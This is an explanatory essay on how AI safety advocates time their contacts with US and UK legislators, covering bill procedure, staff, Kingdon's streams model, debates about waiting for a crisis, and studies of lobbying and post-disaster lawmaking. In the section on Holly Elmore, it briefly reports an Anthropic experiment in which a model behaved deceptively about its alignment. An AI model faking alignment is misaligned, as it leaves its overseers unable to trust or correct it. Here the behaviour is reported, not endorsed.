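# How AI safety advocates should engage legislators: timing, staff relationships and prepared proposals

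## How a legislature takes up an issue

AI safety advocates are people and organisations that want governments to reduce the risk of severe harm from the most advanced AI systems. Much of their work is with legislators. They ask members of the US Congress, US state legislatures and the UK Parliament to sign a statement, hold a hearing, sponsor a bill or vote for one. The specific act they want from a legislator is called the request or, among campaigners, the "ask".

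Advocates have to decide when to contact a legislator's office, whom to get to know there, and how much of a bill to draft before anyone wants it. Many of them believe that those who prepare early will succeed when a legislature takes up their issue. This is a hypothesis, and testing it requires some knowledge of how a bill moves, where it tends to fail, and who works on it at each stage.

### Who the advocates are and what they want

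In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a joint letter to the leaders of the US Senate. Some signatories work mainly on AI, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute. Others, such as Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, came to AI from other issues. The signatories asked for binding safety standards set by government rather than industry, mandatory independent evaluation of advanced models, and a federal law that leaves states free to go further. With the last request they opposed preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject.

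Some other requests are milder, such as protection for whistleblowers inside AI companies and a duty to report incidents to Congress. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would set up a new federal department for AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The House version would bar training or modifying systems above a set amount of computing power (10²⁵ operations, at first) until the department has its staff and rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. It would also ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or could disempower humanity. ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs legislators one by one, also wants superintelligence prohibited.

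AI companies also make requests. Anthropic circulated a draft bill among lawmakers in October 2026. It would let the federal government block the most dangerous releases but would also override certain state laws, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. A month later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined further rules, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported his outline alongside Casar's reply that only a ban would be enough. A congressional aide may therefore hear contradictory requests from "the AI safety people" in the same week.

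### The path of a bill through Congress

Only a member of the House of Representatives or the Senate can introduce a bill, so an outside group needs a member to sponsor its proposal. The bill then goes to a committee, a standing panel of members that specialises in certain subjects. Casar's bill went to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and the Sanders version went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

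The committee chair is the first person who can stop a bill. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, explains in *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) that each committee receives far more bills than it could examine, and that the chair chooses which ones get a hearing or a markup. At a markup, members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. A chair who dislikes a bill can stop it by not scheduling it, without arguing against it or holding a vote.

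Majority party leaders then largely decide what reaches the House floor. They can bring up a bill under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. Otherwise, they ask the Rules Committee, where their party holds nine of the thirteen seats, to write the terms of debate for that bill.

Individual members have more power in the Senate than in the House, and leaders have less. The Senate can take up a bill at once if no senator objects. If one does, the majority leader usually needs 60 of the 100 votes to begin debate and 60 again to end it, even though the final vote takes only a simple majority. This procedure also uses up days of floor time, so a single objection can block a minor bill that most senators would have supported.

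Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber and rarely succeeds, so Congress normally has to accommodate the president's position while it is still writing the bill. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the November 2026 election gave Democrats control of both chambers, argues that 60 Senate votes for an AI bill are probably within reach, but that the 67 senators and 290 representatives needed to override President Trump are not, at least without weakening the bill. This is a forecast by people who want such a law, not a count of votes.

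A bill also has to become law within the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. Casar and Sanders introduced theirs in late September 2026, with a little over three months left. If the bills haven't become law when that Congress ends in January 2027, they lapse, and the sponsors have to reintroduce them with new bill numbers and perhaps different committee chairs.

Must-pass bills, which Congress has to enact regularly, are attractive to advocates. A provision inside one, such as the annual defence bill, needs no floor time of its own, and a president who objects to it has to veto the whole bill. Senate amendments also do not usually have to concern the same subject as the bill, unless the Senate has voted to limit debate. However, few people control what goes into these bills. An advocate who wants a clause in the defence bill has to persuade the committee leaders who write the bill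 and the negotiators who settle its final version, and has to do so on the bill's timetable.

### Britain and the American states

In the UK Parliament, the government holds most of these powers. Ministers introduce almost all legislation and largely control the House of Commons' time. Hachette Learning, an educational publisher, counts 357 bills that became Acts between the 2015 and 2024 general elections, 255 of them government bills.

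MPs who are not ministers can introduce private members' bills, but few become law. Between 2010 and 2024, more than 2,500 were introduced and 110 became law, according to the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills*. The Commons normally sets aside only 13 Fridays in a session for them, and an opponent can talk until the time runs out. Three-quarters of the successful bills came from MPs chosen by lottery at the start of the session. Some of those MPs had taken a ready-made text from a government department that wanted a small measure passed but had no slot for it.

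A failed private member's bill can still prompt the government to act. In 2018 one MP's objection blocked a bill against upskirting (taking photographs under someone's clothes), and the government then introduced its own bill. An advocate in London who approaches an ordinary MP is therefore mostly asking them to put pressure on the government.

An American state legislature works more like Congress, with committees, two chambers everywhere except Nebraska, and a governor who can veto bills. Most states have no equivalent of the Senate's 60-vote rule, and many legislatures sit for only part of the year, so a bill can pass or fail within months. States have also been busier than Congress on AI. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026. That volume is one reason preemption matters so much to both sides,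 since a single federal clause could undo years of work in the states.

### Who does the work

Legislators leave most of the close reading and writing of bills to their aides, so an advocate will spend far more time with aides than with members.

Personal office staff work for one legislator and cover many subjects. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted an average of 15 in each House office, with about eight in Washington and the rest in the member's district. By law, an office may have no more than 18 permanent employees, plus up to four who are part-time or temporary. Some of the staff in Washington handle scheduling and press, so fewer than eight work on legislation. According to LegBranch, a website on how Congress functions, surveys of congressional staff from 2017 and 2019 found that the average legislative aide works on two to six issue areas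 every day, so the person who covers AI may well cover health care and farming too. The surveys also found that staff stay on Capitol Hill for 3.1 years on average.

Committee staff specialise in their committee's subjects and do much of the detailed work on its bills. Either the majority or the minority party employs them, and the chair's staff have more say over which bills advance. House committees had 1,170 aides in 2023, 38 percent fewer than in 1977, while members' personal offices had 6,680. The Committee on Science had 44 aides for everything in its remit, and Energy and Commerce had 88. One committee aide is usually more useful than several personal office aides to an advocate who wants to change a bill's wording.

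Official drafters turn a policy into legal language. In the House, they work in the Office of the Legislative Counsel, which serves members and committees confidentially and without regard to party. Because the office does not serve the public, an advocacy group cannot hire its lawyers or send them a draft, but it can give a text to a member's office, and the member can ask the drafters to review it. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel* lists advice on drafts "prepared by others" among the drafters' duties. House rules do not require members to use the office. State arrangements vary. Vermont's equivalent office also provides policy analysis under the Vermont General Assembly's *Functions; confidentiality* statute, so its lawyers may help shape a proposal as well as word it.

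Congress lacks a large body of its own technical experts. It had one, the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced some 750 reports over 23 years before Congress abolished it in the 1990s. A newer team of more than 100 at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, does part of the same work. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff, told Transformer that aides come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given no further direction. This gives an opening to safety advocates and equally to AI companies, which run their own briefings and have more money to spend on them.

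### Four terms for timing and preparation

Suppose a road bridge collapses during rush hour. The collapse is a *focusing event*, a sudden, visible and harmful event that draws the attention of the public and legislators to a problem at the same time. For the next few months, the legislature is ready to vote on bridge inspections, which it had ignored for ten years. Those months are a *policy window*, a short period in which a legislature is willing to act on an issue it normally leaves alone.

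A *standing relationship* is repeated contact that exists before any request. For example, an engineer might speak to the transport committee's aide every few months for two years without wanting anything in particular. A *prepared proposal* is a policy written down before anyone needs it. The engineer might have two pages setting out which bridges to inspect, how often, and who should pay. A prepared proposal can be as short as a one-page memo or as long as a full statute, like the Anthropic draft.

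A focusing event does not guarantee a window. The signatories of the September 2026 letter wrote that the summer's incidents involving groups of AI agents, together with the accounts of several whistleblowers, demanded a strong response from the Senate, but the Senate may not have been willing to give one. Windows also open without a disaster, for instance when an election changes the committee chairs or a must-pass bill comes due.

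### What people mean by influence

Campaigners, donors and political scientists all speak of influence, and they use the word for at least four different results.

A meeting shows only that an aide or a member gave up half an hour. Meetings are the easiest result to count and the weakest evidence of anything else. In the abstract of *More than Mere Access* (2023), an article listed on the page of James Madison University's *Congress Overwhelmed* project, Furnas, LaPira and colleagues write that donors and corporate interests get more access to Congress and that policy tends to reflect their preferences. But they say it is unclear how access turns into influence, because researchers cannot watch the meetings. To get around this, they ran a survey experiment with 436 congressional staffers.

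*Changing what an office attends to* means moving a subject up a crowded list, so that the aide writes a memo about it or the member asks about it at a hearing. A bill can do this even if it has no prospect of becoming law. Six weeks before the election, Sanders said of the ban he had just proposed, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

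Changing a bill's text can matter a great deal without outsiders noticing. If someone persuaded Casar to raise the computing threshold in his bill tenfold, the bill would cover fewer companies, and its chance of passing might hardly change.

Changing whether a bill passes is the kind of influence most people imagine, and it is the hardest to show, because it requires knowing what would have happened without the advocate. Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), as cited in *What Role Do Interest Groups Play in House Committees* (2019), found that one of the few things that predicted success for organised interests was the number of allies they had among mid-ranking legislators, such as committee and subcommittee chairs. The rules would lead one to expect this, since chairs decide which bills move. But a group may win because it has cultivated chairs, or chairs may be its allies because they already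 wanted the same things, and the finding doesn't show which.

Progress on one of the four can set back another. A sponsor who needs 67 senators instead of 60 will have to give up provisions to win the extra votes, and 80,000 Hours expects that an AI bill weakened enough to survive a veto might not be especially useful.

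## The dispute over when to press legislators

An advocate with a draft bill and a meeting with a congressional aide still has to decide whether to ask for anything. Some people with Washington experience think a request before a crisis wastes the meeting and may spoil later ones. Others think a group that waits for a crisis will have too few contacts and too little time when it comes. Both sides want advocates to prepare, but they disagree about how much harm an early request does and whether a useful crisis will come.

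### Waiting for a crisis

The best-known argument for waiting comes from the economist Milton Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom*. Friedman wrote that only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change, and that "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". On this view, someone with an unpopular idea should develop it and keep it available until politicians need it.

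JohnofCharleston (2025), in *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, applied this to people who worry about AI and are new to Washington. In his experience, congressional staff are easier to meet than these newcomers assume, and often agree with what they hear, but then do nothing. He argues that so many people can block a change in federal policy that everyone presumes nothing will happen, and nobody wants to start work on a bill that will go nowhere. The newcomers instead suspect that they met the wrong person or that a lobbyist is working against them. A crisis, in his account, lets everyone expect action at the same time. He puts his belief in Friedman's account at about 90 percent, and his main quibble is with the word "only".

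Waiting on these terms still takes a lot of work. JohnofCharleston advises advocates to study how officials would perceive different crises, and not to act on those that fit poorly. When a good enough crisis arrives, he says, they should point out that they predicted it and produce a binder of proposals. He recommends publishing the predictions beforehand so that advocates can prove they made them.

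His warning about early requests is more contentious. He says policymakers dislike being asked to help make an unpopular idea acceptable, because that work is slow and rarely succeeds. He doesn't think they mind radical opinions, and says most will happily share one of their own. But an advocate who asks for this kind of help seems not to understand their constraints, so they judge that person "not serious" and stop considering the advocate's suggestions, while remaining friendly. If he is right, advocates can lose their influence without noticing, since a polite dismissal feels much like a good meeting. This also makes the claim hard to check, and he gives no count of offices that reacted this way.

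One reader of the essay replied that policymakers know ideas can become acceptable gradually, and that they usually go along with advocates who admit this is the aim. The reader's examples were the conservative legal movement and the renewable energy movement. JohnofCharleston's wording allows for this, because he makes an exception for advocates who know what they are doing and explain how they expect change to happen. On that reading, an advocate can ask an aide for help with a long campaign if both recognise it as one, but shouldn't ask the aide to back a hopeless bill as if it were about to pass. Another reader objected that the Trump administration had made many changes that most people in politics had considered unacceptable, without a crisis to prompt them.

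### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon gave a more careful account of the same pattern in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, first published in 1984. His account can also explain the Trump example, because a change of government can open a policy window, just as a disaster can. *Travelling Far and Wide?* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) summarises the model as three "streams" that run through a political system more or less independently.

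In the problem stream, people try to persuade policymakers that a condition is a problem government should deal with. A worsening statistic, a focusing event or bad results from an existing programme can help them make the case. In the policy stream, specialists propose, criticise and combine ideas. The ideas that last tend to be technically workable, affordable, consistent with the specialists' values and likely to win a majority. The political stream consists of who governs, the balance of parties in the legislature, what interest groups want and how politicians perceive the public mood. For an AI bill in late 2026, the summer's incidents with AI agents belong to the problem stream, a draft auditing rule to the policy stream, and the Democrats' victory in November to the political stream.

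A window opens when something changes in the problem stream or the political stream. Better drafting alone will never open one. Once it opens, someone has to attach the proposal to the problem, and an elected leader has to gather the votes. Herweg and colleagues note that the policy change may not follow even when all three streams are ready.

Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, explains that policymakers' attention moves quickly from one issue to the next, while a workable proposal for major change can take years or decades to develop. During that time many participants amend the idea and get used to it, a process Kingdon called "softening up". This is a reason not to hold proposals back until a crisis, because proposals that nobody has read have not been through that process, however good they are. Under Kingdon's model, advocates should therefore start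 discussing a proposal years in advance, but they need not seek an early vote.

The right amount of pressure may also depend on the legislature. Kingdon compared advocates in US federal politics to surfers waiting for a big wave. Cairney reports that later studies of smaller countries and subnational governments found people who could, under some conditions, do more to create their own opportunities. This suggests that pressing early makes more sense in a state capitol than in Congress.

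The model does not predict when a window will open, how long it will last, or which of several prepared proposals will win. It is also hard to refute, because an advocate can explain any success by saying that the streams met and any failure by saying that one was missing. Cairney regards the metaphor's flexibility as both its weakness and the reason for its popularity. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, observed that few scholars had tried to assess the approach as a whole. The model is more useful as a checklist for advocates than as evidence that early preparation helps.

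### Pressing at once

Jason Green-Lowe led the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group with its own model bill. In 2025, he responded to people who wanted to do more research first by arguing that the time for a large advocacy effort had already come.

Some of Green-Lowe's opponents said that nobody yet knew which policies would help. He replied that advocates can be unsure about the best rule and still be confident that having no rules is wrong. At a minimum, he wanted developers to consult someone else, such as an insurer, an auditor or a regulator, before releasing a billion-dollar model. He estimated that a strict version would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion. He compared this with a 0.1 percent chance of avoiding a billion deaths, which is worth $1 trillion if each life is valued at $1 million. The arithmetic is correct, but the 0.1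 percent is an assumption, and his opponents question whether a given policy would reduce the risk at all.

Others said that advocates had not yet learned how to persuade politicians, or that the movement lacked senior political people. He answered that people learn politics by practising it, and that a group with enough money can recruit experienced advocates and train new ones. He also argued that delay would not prevent a fight, because Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, by his count, and at least one of them would notice an AI bill whenever it appeared. Leticia García Martínez quotes this count in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

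His better argument is that regulation takes a long time. In May 2025 he estimated that even a bill with massive support would not produce working regulations until about October 2027, because an agency has to hire staff, write rules and give companies time to comply. If advocates had to build the support first, he expected the date to slip to around 2030. A crisis can speed up the votes in Congress, but it probably does less to speed up the work that follows.

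But pressing legislators early risks a damaging defeat. Green-Lowe himself cites the writer Anton Leicht, who worried that California's failure to enact SB 1047, a fairly modest AI safety bill, might lead policymakers elsewhere to conclude that the case for such a bill was weak if even California would not adopt one. Green-Lowe replied that years of warnings without any bill would make advocates look insincere. That is plausible, but it shows only that waiting is also risky, not which risk is larger.

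He also told a reader that his group had mainly been getting legislation ready, talking to people about it and preparing for a crisis. The group also encouraged legislators to pass the bill immediately, but he had not been very hopeful that they would. He and JohnofCharleston recommend much of the same work, but they differ over whether to add a request for immediate action and how much money to spend before a crisis.

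### Building awareness first

By contrast, García Martínez, who briefs UK parliamentarians for ControlAI, describes the group's campaign as a "deliberate bet" that a problem has to become common knowledge before anyone can solve it. Common knowledge means that legislators know about the risk and know that their colleagues know. The first supporters are the hardest to win because each takes a risk almost alone. Later ones are easier because they see trusted colleagues on the list of supporters, and existing supporters make introductions. If awareness does grow this way, a year of work achieves more when it is done early.

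When ControlAI showed its campaign statement to some staffers and MPs, they all said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians eventually signed it. This is some evidence against the fear of looking "not serious", at least for mild requests. The evidence is weaker for bolder requests, because signing a statement is a much smaller commitment for an MP than fighting for a bill, and anyone who thought less of ControlAI after a meeting had no reason to tell the group. García Martínez also attributes part of the change to outside events, including the spread of sexualised deepfakes.

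Holly Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, argues that a crisis will not replace advocates' work. Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI. She objects to colleagues who hope for a "warning shot", an event that alerts people to a much larger danger. She finds this hope callous and thinks it rests on a mistake about how people interpret disasters.

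Elmore imagines an AI system that runs the machines in intensive care units and decides that several thousand patients would be better off dead. One hospital reports a power failure and another a faulty software update. Lawyers offer whatever explanation protects their clients. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have lost interest, and some of those still following the story start debating end-of-life care. Elmore argues that an event works as a warning shot only if people already know that such an event would show AI to be dangerous, can recognise it quickly, and can see what to do next. Advocates have to teach them this beforehand.

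The example is invented, so it shows that a disaster could be wasted but not how often that would happen. Elmore also points to a real experiment at Anthropic, in which researchers observed a model behaving deceptively about its alignment. By her account, AI safety researchers had agreed that such a finding would justify shutting down development, but when it came, they argued about what it meant and the opportunity to act passed.

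A reader of Elmore's essay suggested hoping for "windows of opportunity" instead. The reader said a group that expects them would hold some proposals and messages in reserve, build relationships without pushing for change, and avoid language that would reduce its influence today but sound reasonable during a crisis. Elmore answered that she agreed with all the suggestions and saw no conflict with her essay, so long as part of the movement kept doing the slow work. The advice on language does conflict with the approach of ControlAI, which talks about extinction from the first meeting. These writers disagree about whether such plain talk builds credibility or uses it up, and none of them has measured its effect.

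### The pre-positioning hypothesis

*The Pre-Positioning Problem* (2026), the opening essay of a series on AI policy after a crisis, proposes that advocates would have more influence in a crisis if they prepared more beforehand and "positioned themselves and their policies well". Good positioning might include long relationships with legislative staff, a reputation among committee chairs as a source of expert advice, and short proposals that the relevant aides have already seen. It might also include a clear account of the problem that journalists and officials can use before industry supplies its own.

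The author calls this a hypothesis that the series will test. The opening essay supports it with the 2008 bank rescue, the PATRIOT Act and a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, all of which drew on earlier proposals. But the author acknowledges that in all three cases the legislation came out of relationships inside government. Treasury officials, for example, already had access that an outside group would need to obtain. The cases are therefore better evidence that a prepared proposal is valuable than that an outside group can get one adopted.

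A law also passed in all of these cases. Testing whether preparation raises the odds of passage would require looking at prepared proposals that failed without a crisis, and at crises after which legislators did nothing.

### Whether the next crisis would help

A group that plans around a crisis is counting on people to recognise it as an AI crisis. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) assesses several possible crises on criteria including whether each would be sudden and shocking, whether people would blame AI, and whether they would then want less AI development.

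A pandemic that someone created with AI's help would be shocking, but hard to attribute to AI. Investigators have still not settled the origin of COVID-19, or even where the 1918 flu began, and AI's contribution would be harder to show than either. Governments would also use AI in their response, which could leave the public wanting more AI.

Cyberattacks on essential services look more promising on some of these questions. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, the operator shut the pipeline down, and the resulting fuel shortages led the White House to get involved. A 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours made little lasting impression outside the security world. Disruption of daily life therefore seems to matter more than technical sophistication. Investigators can also sometimes tell from the speed of an attack that AI was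 involved. The most likely reaction, however, is to buy AI for defence. Attackers disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, and when the essay appeared nobody had confirmed whether AI was involved.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* concludes that there may be no warning shot that leads to an appropriate response. Its grades are judgements, and its bar is high because it calls for an immediate halt to making general AI systems more capable. A crisis that led only to compulsory incident reports would fail this test but still please many of the groups that wrote to the Senate in September 2026.

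The crisis also has to come in time. *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that early arguments about AI risk often assumed there would be no meaningful warning before a catastrophe. It finds this less convincing now that AI systems are strong at some tasks and weak at others and progress may be slow enough for failures to show. But it adds that almost nobody is working out what to do about ambiguous warnings. *Will there be warning shots?* says there may be, and compares AI with spaceflight. After the Apollo 1 fire killed its crew, NASA's engineers understood their rocket well enough to find the fault and change their methods, but a warning is less useful to people who can't tell what went wrong.

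Even a timely and obvious crisis may help someone other than AI safety advocates. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* (Buck, 2025) describes how the attacks of 11 September 2001 shifted the balance of power inside the Bush administration. Before the attacks, one faction wanted to overthrow hostile governments, and a think tank close to it had called for regime change in Iraq since the late 1990s. The State Department was cautious, other senior officials cared more about Russia and China or about domestic policy, and George W. Bush had campaigned against nation-building. Iraq had nothing to do with the attacks, but they seemed to confirm the first faction's worldview, and that faction came to dominate.

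Buck adds that the public did not call for an invasion until the administration began to argue for one. The war then went badly, which hurt politicians who had supported it and helped opponents such as Barack Obama. He concludes that an AI disaster could empower people whose favourite policy has little to do with what happened, and that they might carry it out terribly. Buck says he is not an expert on the war, and one reader thought he had left out oil as a motive. Another reader raised a smaller episode in AI policy that fits his account. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an excellent model with less computing power than people expected, many analysts argued that this made US limits on chip exports more important. The reader had the impression that DeepSeek's success mostly helped opponents of the limits, including Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, by making the Biden administration's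 policy look ineffective.

Anyone can follow Friedman's advice. If a serious AI incident had occurred in November 2026, legislators would already have had several proposals to choose from, including the Casar and Sanders ban and Anthropic's draft. A group without its own proposal would have had to react to those.

### A calculation with assumed numbers

A simple example, using assumed numbers rather than estimates, shows where the case for early spending is strong and where it fails.

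Suppose a group can afford to build relationships with 100 legislative aides, once. It can spend the money now or wait until a window opens. Each year, a window has a 20 percent chance of opening, and the group loses 30 percent of its contacts because aides leave. A loss of about that size is reasonable given the average stay of 3.1 years in the LegBranch surveys. The group doesn't replace lost contacts, and only the first window matters.

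If the group spends now and the window opens in the first year, it has all 100 contacts. In the second year it has 70, and in the third 49. Weighting each figure by the chance that the first window opens in that year gives an average of about 45. With *p* for the yearly chance of a window and *d* for the yearly loss, both as fractions, the formula is:

100 × *p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*)

| Yearly chance of a window | 15% of contacts lost a year | 30% lost a year | 50% lost a year |
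|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43 | 27 | 18 |
| 20% | 63 | 45 | 33 |
| 50% | 87 | 77 | 67 |

A group that waits loses nothing in the meantime, but has to introduce itself when aides are busiest and have other people to call. Suppose it can build only 20 relationships before the window closes. Early spending then wins by 45 relationships to 20, and remains the better choice unless the yearly chance of a window is below about 7 percent. If the group that waits could build 60, waiting would win unless the yearly chance were above 31 percent. The result therefore depends mostly on how much a group can do after the window opens. Kingdon's model and the pre-positioning hypothesis both imply that it can do little, but neither includes an estimate of how much.

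The same calculation can account for JohnofCharleston's warning. If early requests led a quarter of the aides to dismiss the group, its average would fall from 45 to 34, still well above 20. Waiting would be the better choice only if the requests alienated more than half of the aides.

Now suppose that a law will come too late unless a window opens within three years. If one does open in that time, the group that spent early has 77 contacts on average, which strengthens the case for spending early. But there is a 51 percent chance that none opens, in which case the crisis both plans were meant for doesn't come in time. The early contacts would then be useful only if they could help pass a law in ordinary times.

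## Studies of early lobbying and of laws passed after disasters

The case for spending early on lobbying depends on how much a group can still do after a policy window opens. Political scientists have partly measured this, mostly by surveying lobbyists and counting bills, hearings and meetings. Their data come largely from firms, trade associations and established groups, and from issues other than AI.

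### Starting early in the Covid-19 pandemic

In *Is there a first mover advantage in lobbying?* (2023), Michele Crepaz, Marcel Hanegraaff and Wiebke Marie Junk tested whether interest groups gain influence by lobbying before others. They used survey data on when groups in ten European democracies began to lobby on Covid-19 policy. They expected an early start to help most when a group had many staff or had been hit hard by the pandemic. Timing did predict influence, but groups that a new policy hardly affected did not benefit from starting early the way affected groups did. The advantage also varied with the size of a group's staff.

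Crepaz, Junk and colleagues (2022) explain the same research project's surveys in detail in their book *Viral Lobbying*, which covers seven countries and the European Union. They sent a questionnaire to 5,945 organisations in the summer of 2020, and 22.7 percent completed it. A second questionnaire a year later had a response rate of 14.3 percent. In each country they approached roughly equal numbers of business associations, professional associations, trade unions, citizen groups and large firms.

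Respondents gave the week between March and May 2020 when they first did political work on the coronavirus. Of the groups that lobbied at all, about 19 percent began in the first week of March and about 22 percent began in April or later, so early and late groups started about a month apart.

The table gives the researchers' estimates for groups that differ in one respect and are otherwise average. "Staff" means full-time employees working on public affairs.

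| Type of group | Lobbied on Covid-19 by end of May 2020 | Began in first week of March, if it lobbied | Own rating of its impact, 2020 (0 to 10) | Policy matched its goals, 2021 (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than one staff member | 66% | 12% | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Five or more staff | 93% | 20% | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Least affected by the pandemic | 56% | 7% | 2.4 | no clear difference |
| Most affected | 94% | 25% | 4.8 | no clear difference |
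| NGOs and citizen groups | similar | 10% | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Business groups and firms | similar | 18% | 4.0 | 5.1 |

In these surveys, "early" means early in a crisis that had already begun, which is the main difficulty in using them to decide whether to prepare beforehand. Covid-19 was widespread in Europe by 11 March 2020, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. The surveys did not compare groups that had written pandemic plans in 2018 with groups that hadn't.

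The closest measure of preparation in the data is the number of public affairs staff a group employed. Among groups with at least five such staff, 20 percent started in the first week, compared with 12 percent of groups with less than one. The gap in self-rated impact was much larger. But groups with more staff usually have other advantages too, such as money and members, so their greater influence may not come from preparation.

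Existing contacts could also explain part of the result. Eady and Rasmussen (2022), in *The Unequal Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Political Interest Representation*, note that governments sought groups' expertise while the crisis made face-to-face lobbying harder. Officials in a hurry presumably called people they already knew. A group with good contacts might then start sooner and have more influence, even if starting early made no difference.

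### The limits of self-rated influence

Crepaz and colleagues asked lobbying groups about their influence in three ways. Groups rated their own impact on decisions about the pandemic at an average of 3.7 out of 10 in 2020. Their average rating was 4.8 for how far policy matched their goals, which political scientists call preference attainment, and 5.3 for their satisfaction with how far policy had taken account of organisations like theirs. Groups therefore got more of what they wanted than they took credit for. That makes sense, because a policy can suit a group by luck or because someone else lobbied for it.

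The three measures rank the groups differently. The hardest-hit groups rated their own impact twice as high as the least affected groups did, yet policy matched their goals no better, and they were slightly less satisfied with it. Crepaz and colleagues suggest that the benefits of their lobbying spread to others. For example, the travel industry's push for rescue money may have made governments more willing to support shops too. Alternatively, hard-hit groups may have worked harder and assumed that their work had influenced policy. Earlier research cited in the book found that lobbyists somewhat overestimate their impact, but to a similar degree across different types of group.

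This weakens the evidence for a first-mover advantage. The 2020 survey recorded when groups started lobbying but not their preference attainment, so any link it shows between an early start and influence rests on what groups believed about their own work or felt about the outcome. A group that began in the first week of March had also been lobbying longer when the questionnaire arrived, which gave it more reason to think it had achieved something.

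Preference attainment is also a flawed measure, because the groups reported it themselves too and a group that asks for little will usually get most of what it asks for. An AI safety group would face the same problem if it counted how many of the provisions it wanted were in a new law.

### Disasters that changed the agenda and disasters that changed the law

A disaster can get legislators to discuss a subject without getting them to pass a law. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied this difference by comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to student notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, he classified congressional testimony by its tone and by whom the witness represented. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland reports that most focusing events changed the dominant issues in their policy area, and that interest groups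 then often tried to widen or contain the debate.

Disasters led less regularly to changes in the law. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil along the coast of Alaska. Public outrage over the visible damage ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation, according to the publisher's summary of Birkland's *After Disaster*. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, partly because its effects were hard to see. The effects of many AI incidents, such as a break-in to a computer system, would also be hard for the public to see.

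The oil spill case fits the hypothesis that a prepared proposal succeeds when a crisis arrives, and it shows how long such a proposal can fail without a crisis. But Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act about 17 months after the spill, which was probably enough time to write a bill from scratch. The old bills may have made the law better or quicker to pass, but the case can't show that Congress needed them.

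Earthquakes and hurricanes make a more useful comparison, because both recur and nobody is to blame for either. Lecture slides on Birkland's book, also from MIT OpenCourseWare, list the main topic of testimony at hearings on each. At hearings about a particular earthquake, witnesses mainly discussed relief for the victims, while at other earthquake hearings they mainly discussed a federal programme to reduce damage from future earthquakes. Witnesses at hurricane hearings mainly discussed relief, whether or not the hearing concerned a particular hurricane.

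According to another set of student notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Birkland attributes the difference to the broader and more cohesive coalition of people working on earthquakes. If he is right, specialists can keep prevention on the agenda by continuing to work between disasters. But the earthquake specialists did not make it the main subject right after a disaster, when legislators wanted to help people whose houses had collapsed. The comparison covers only two kinds of disaster, and it measures what people discussed in testimony, so it doesn't show that the coalition changed any law.

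### Gun laws after mass shootings

Mass shootings happen at unpredictable times and in many states, so they allow a better test than a handful of famous disasters. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, collected 20,409 gun bills from the 50 state legislatures between 1990 and 2014, of which 3,199 became law. They compared changes in a state's legislation after a mass shooting with changes in other states over the same period. They included shootings that killed at least four people, three or more of them unrelated to the killer, and had no connection to gangs or other crime.

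In the year after a mass shooting, legislators in the state where it happened introduced about 15 percent more gun bills, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death raised the number by another 2.3 percent. Mass shootings caused only about 0.13 percent of US gun deaths in the period, so legislators were responding to much more than the overall death toll. They also introduced more bills after shootings that received more media coverage.

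Luca and colleagues found that where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of enacted laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a shooting. They found no significant effect on enacted laws where Democrats were in control, and no significant increase in laws that tightened restrictions.

Public opinion doesn't easily explain this. Newman and Hartman found in *Mass Shootings and Public Support for Gun Control* that people who lived closer to a mass shooting were more likely to support stricter gun control. Luca and colleagues point instead to research on which issues parties emphasise. A majority party tends to legislate on subjects where voters already trust it, and in those years voters trusted Republicans on guns. A shooting put guns on the agenda, and the majority then passed the kind of gun law it already favoured.

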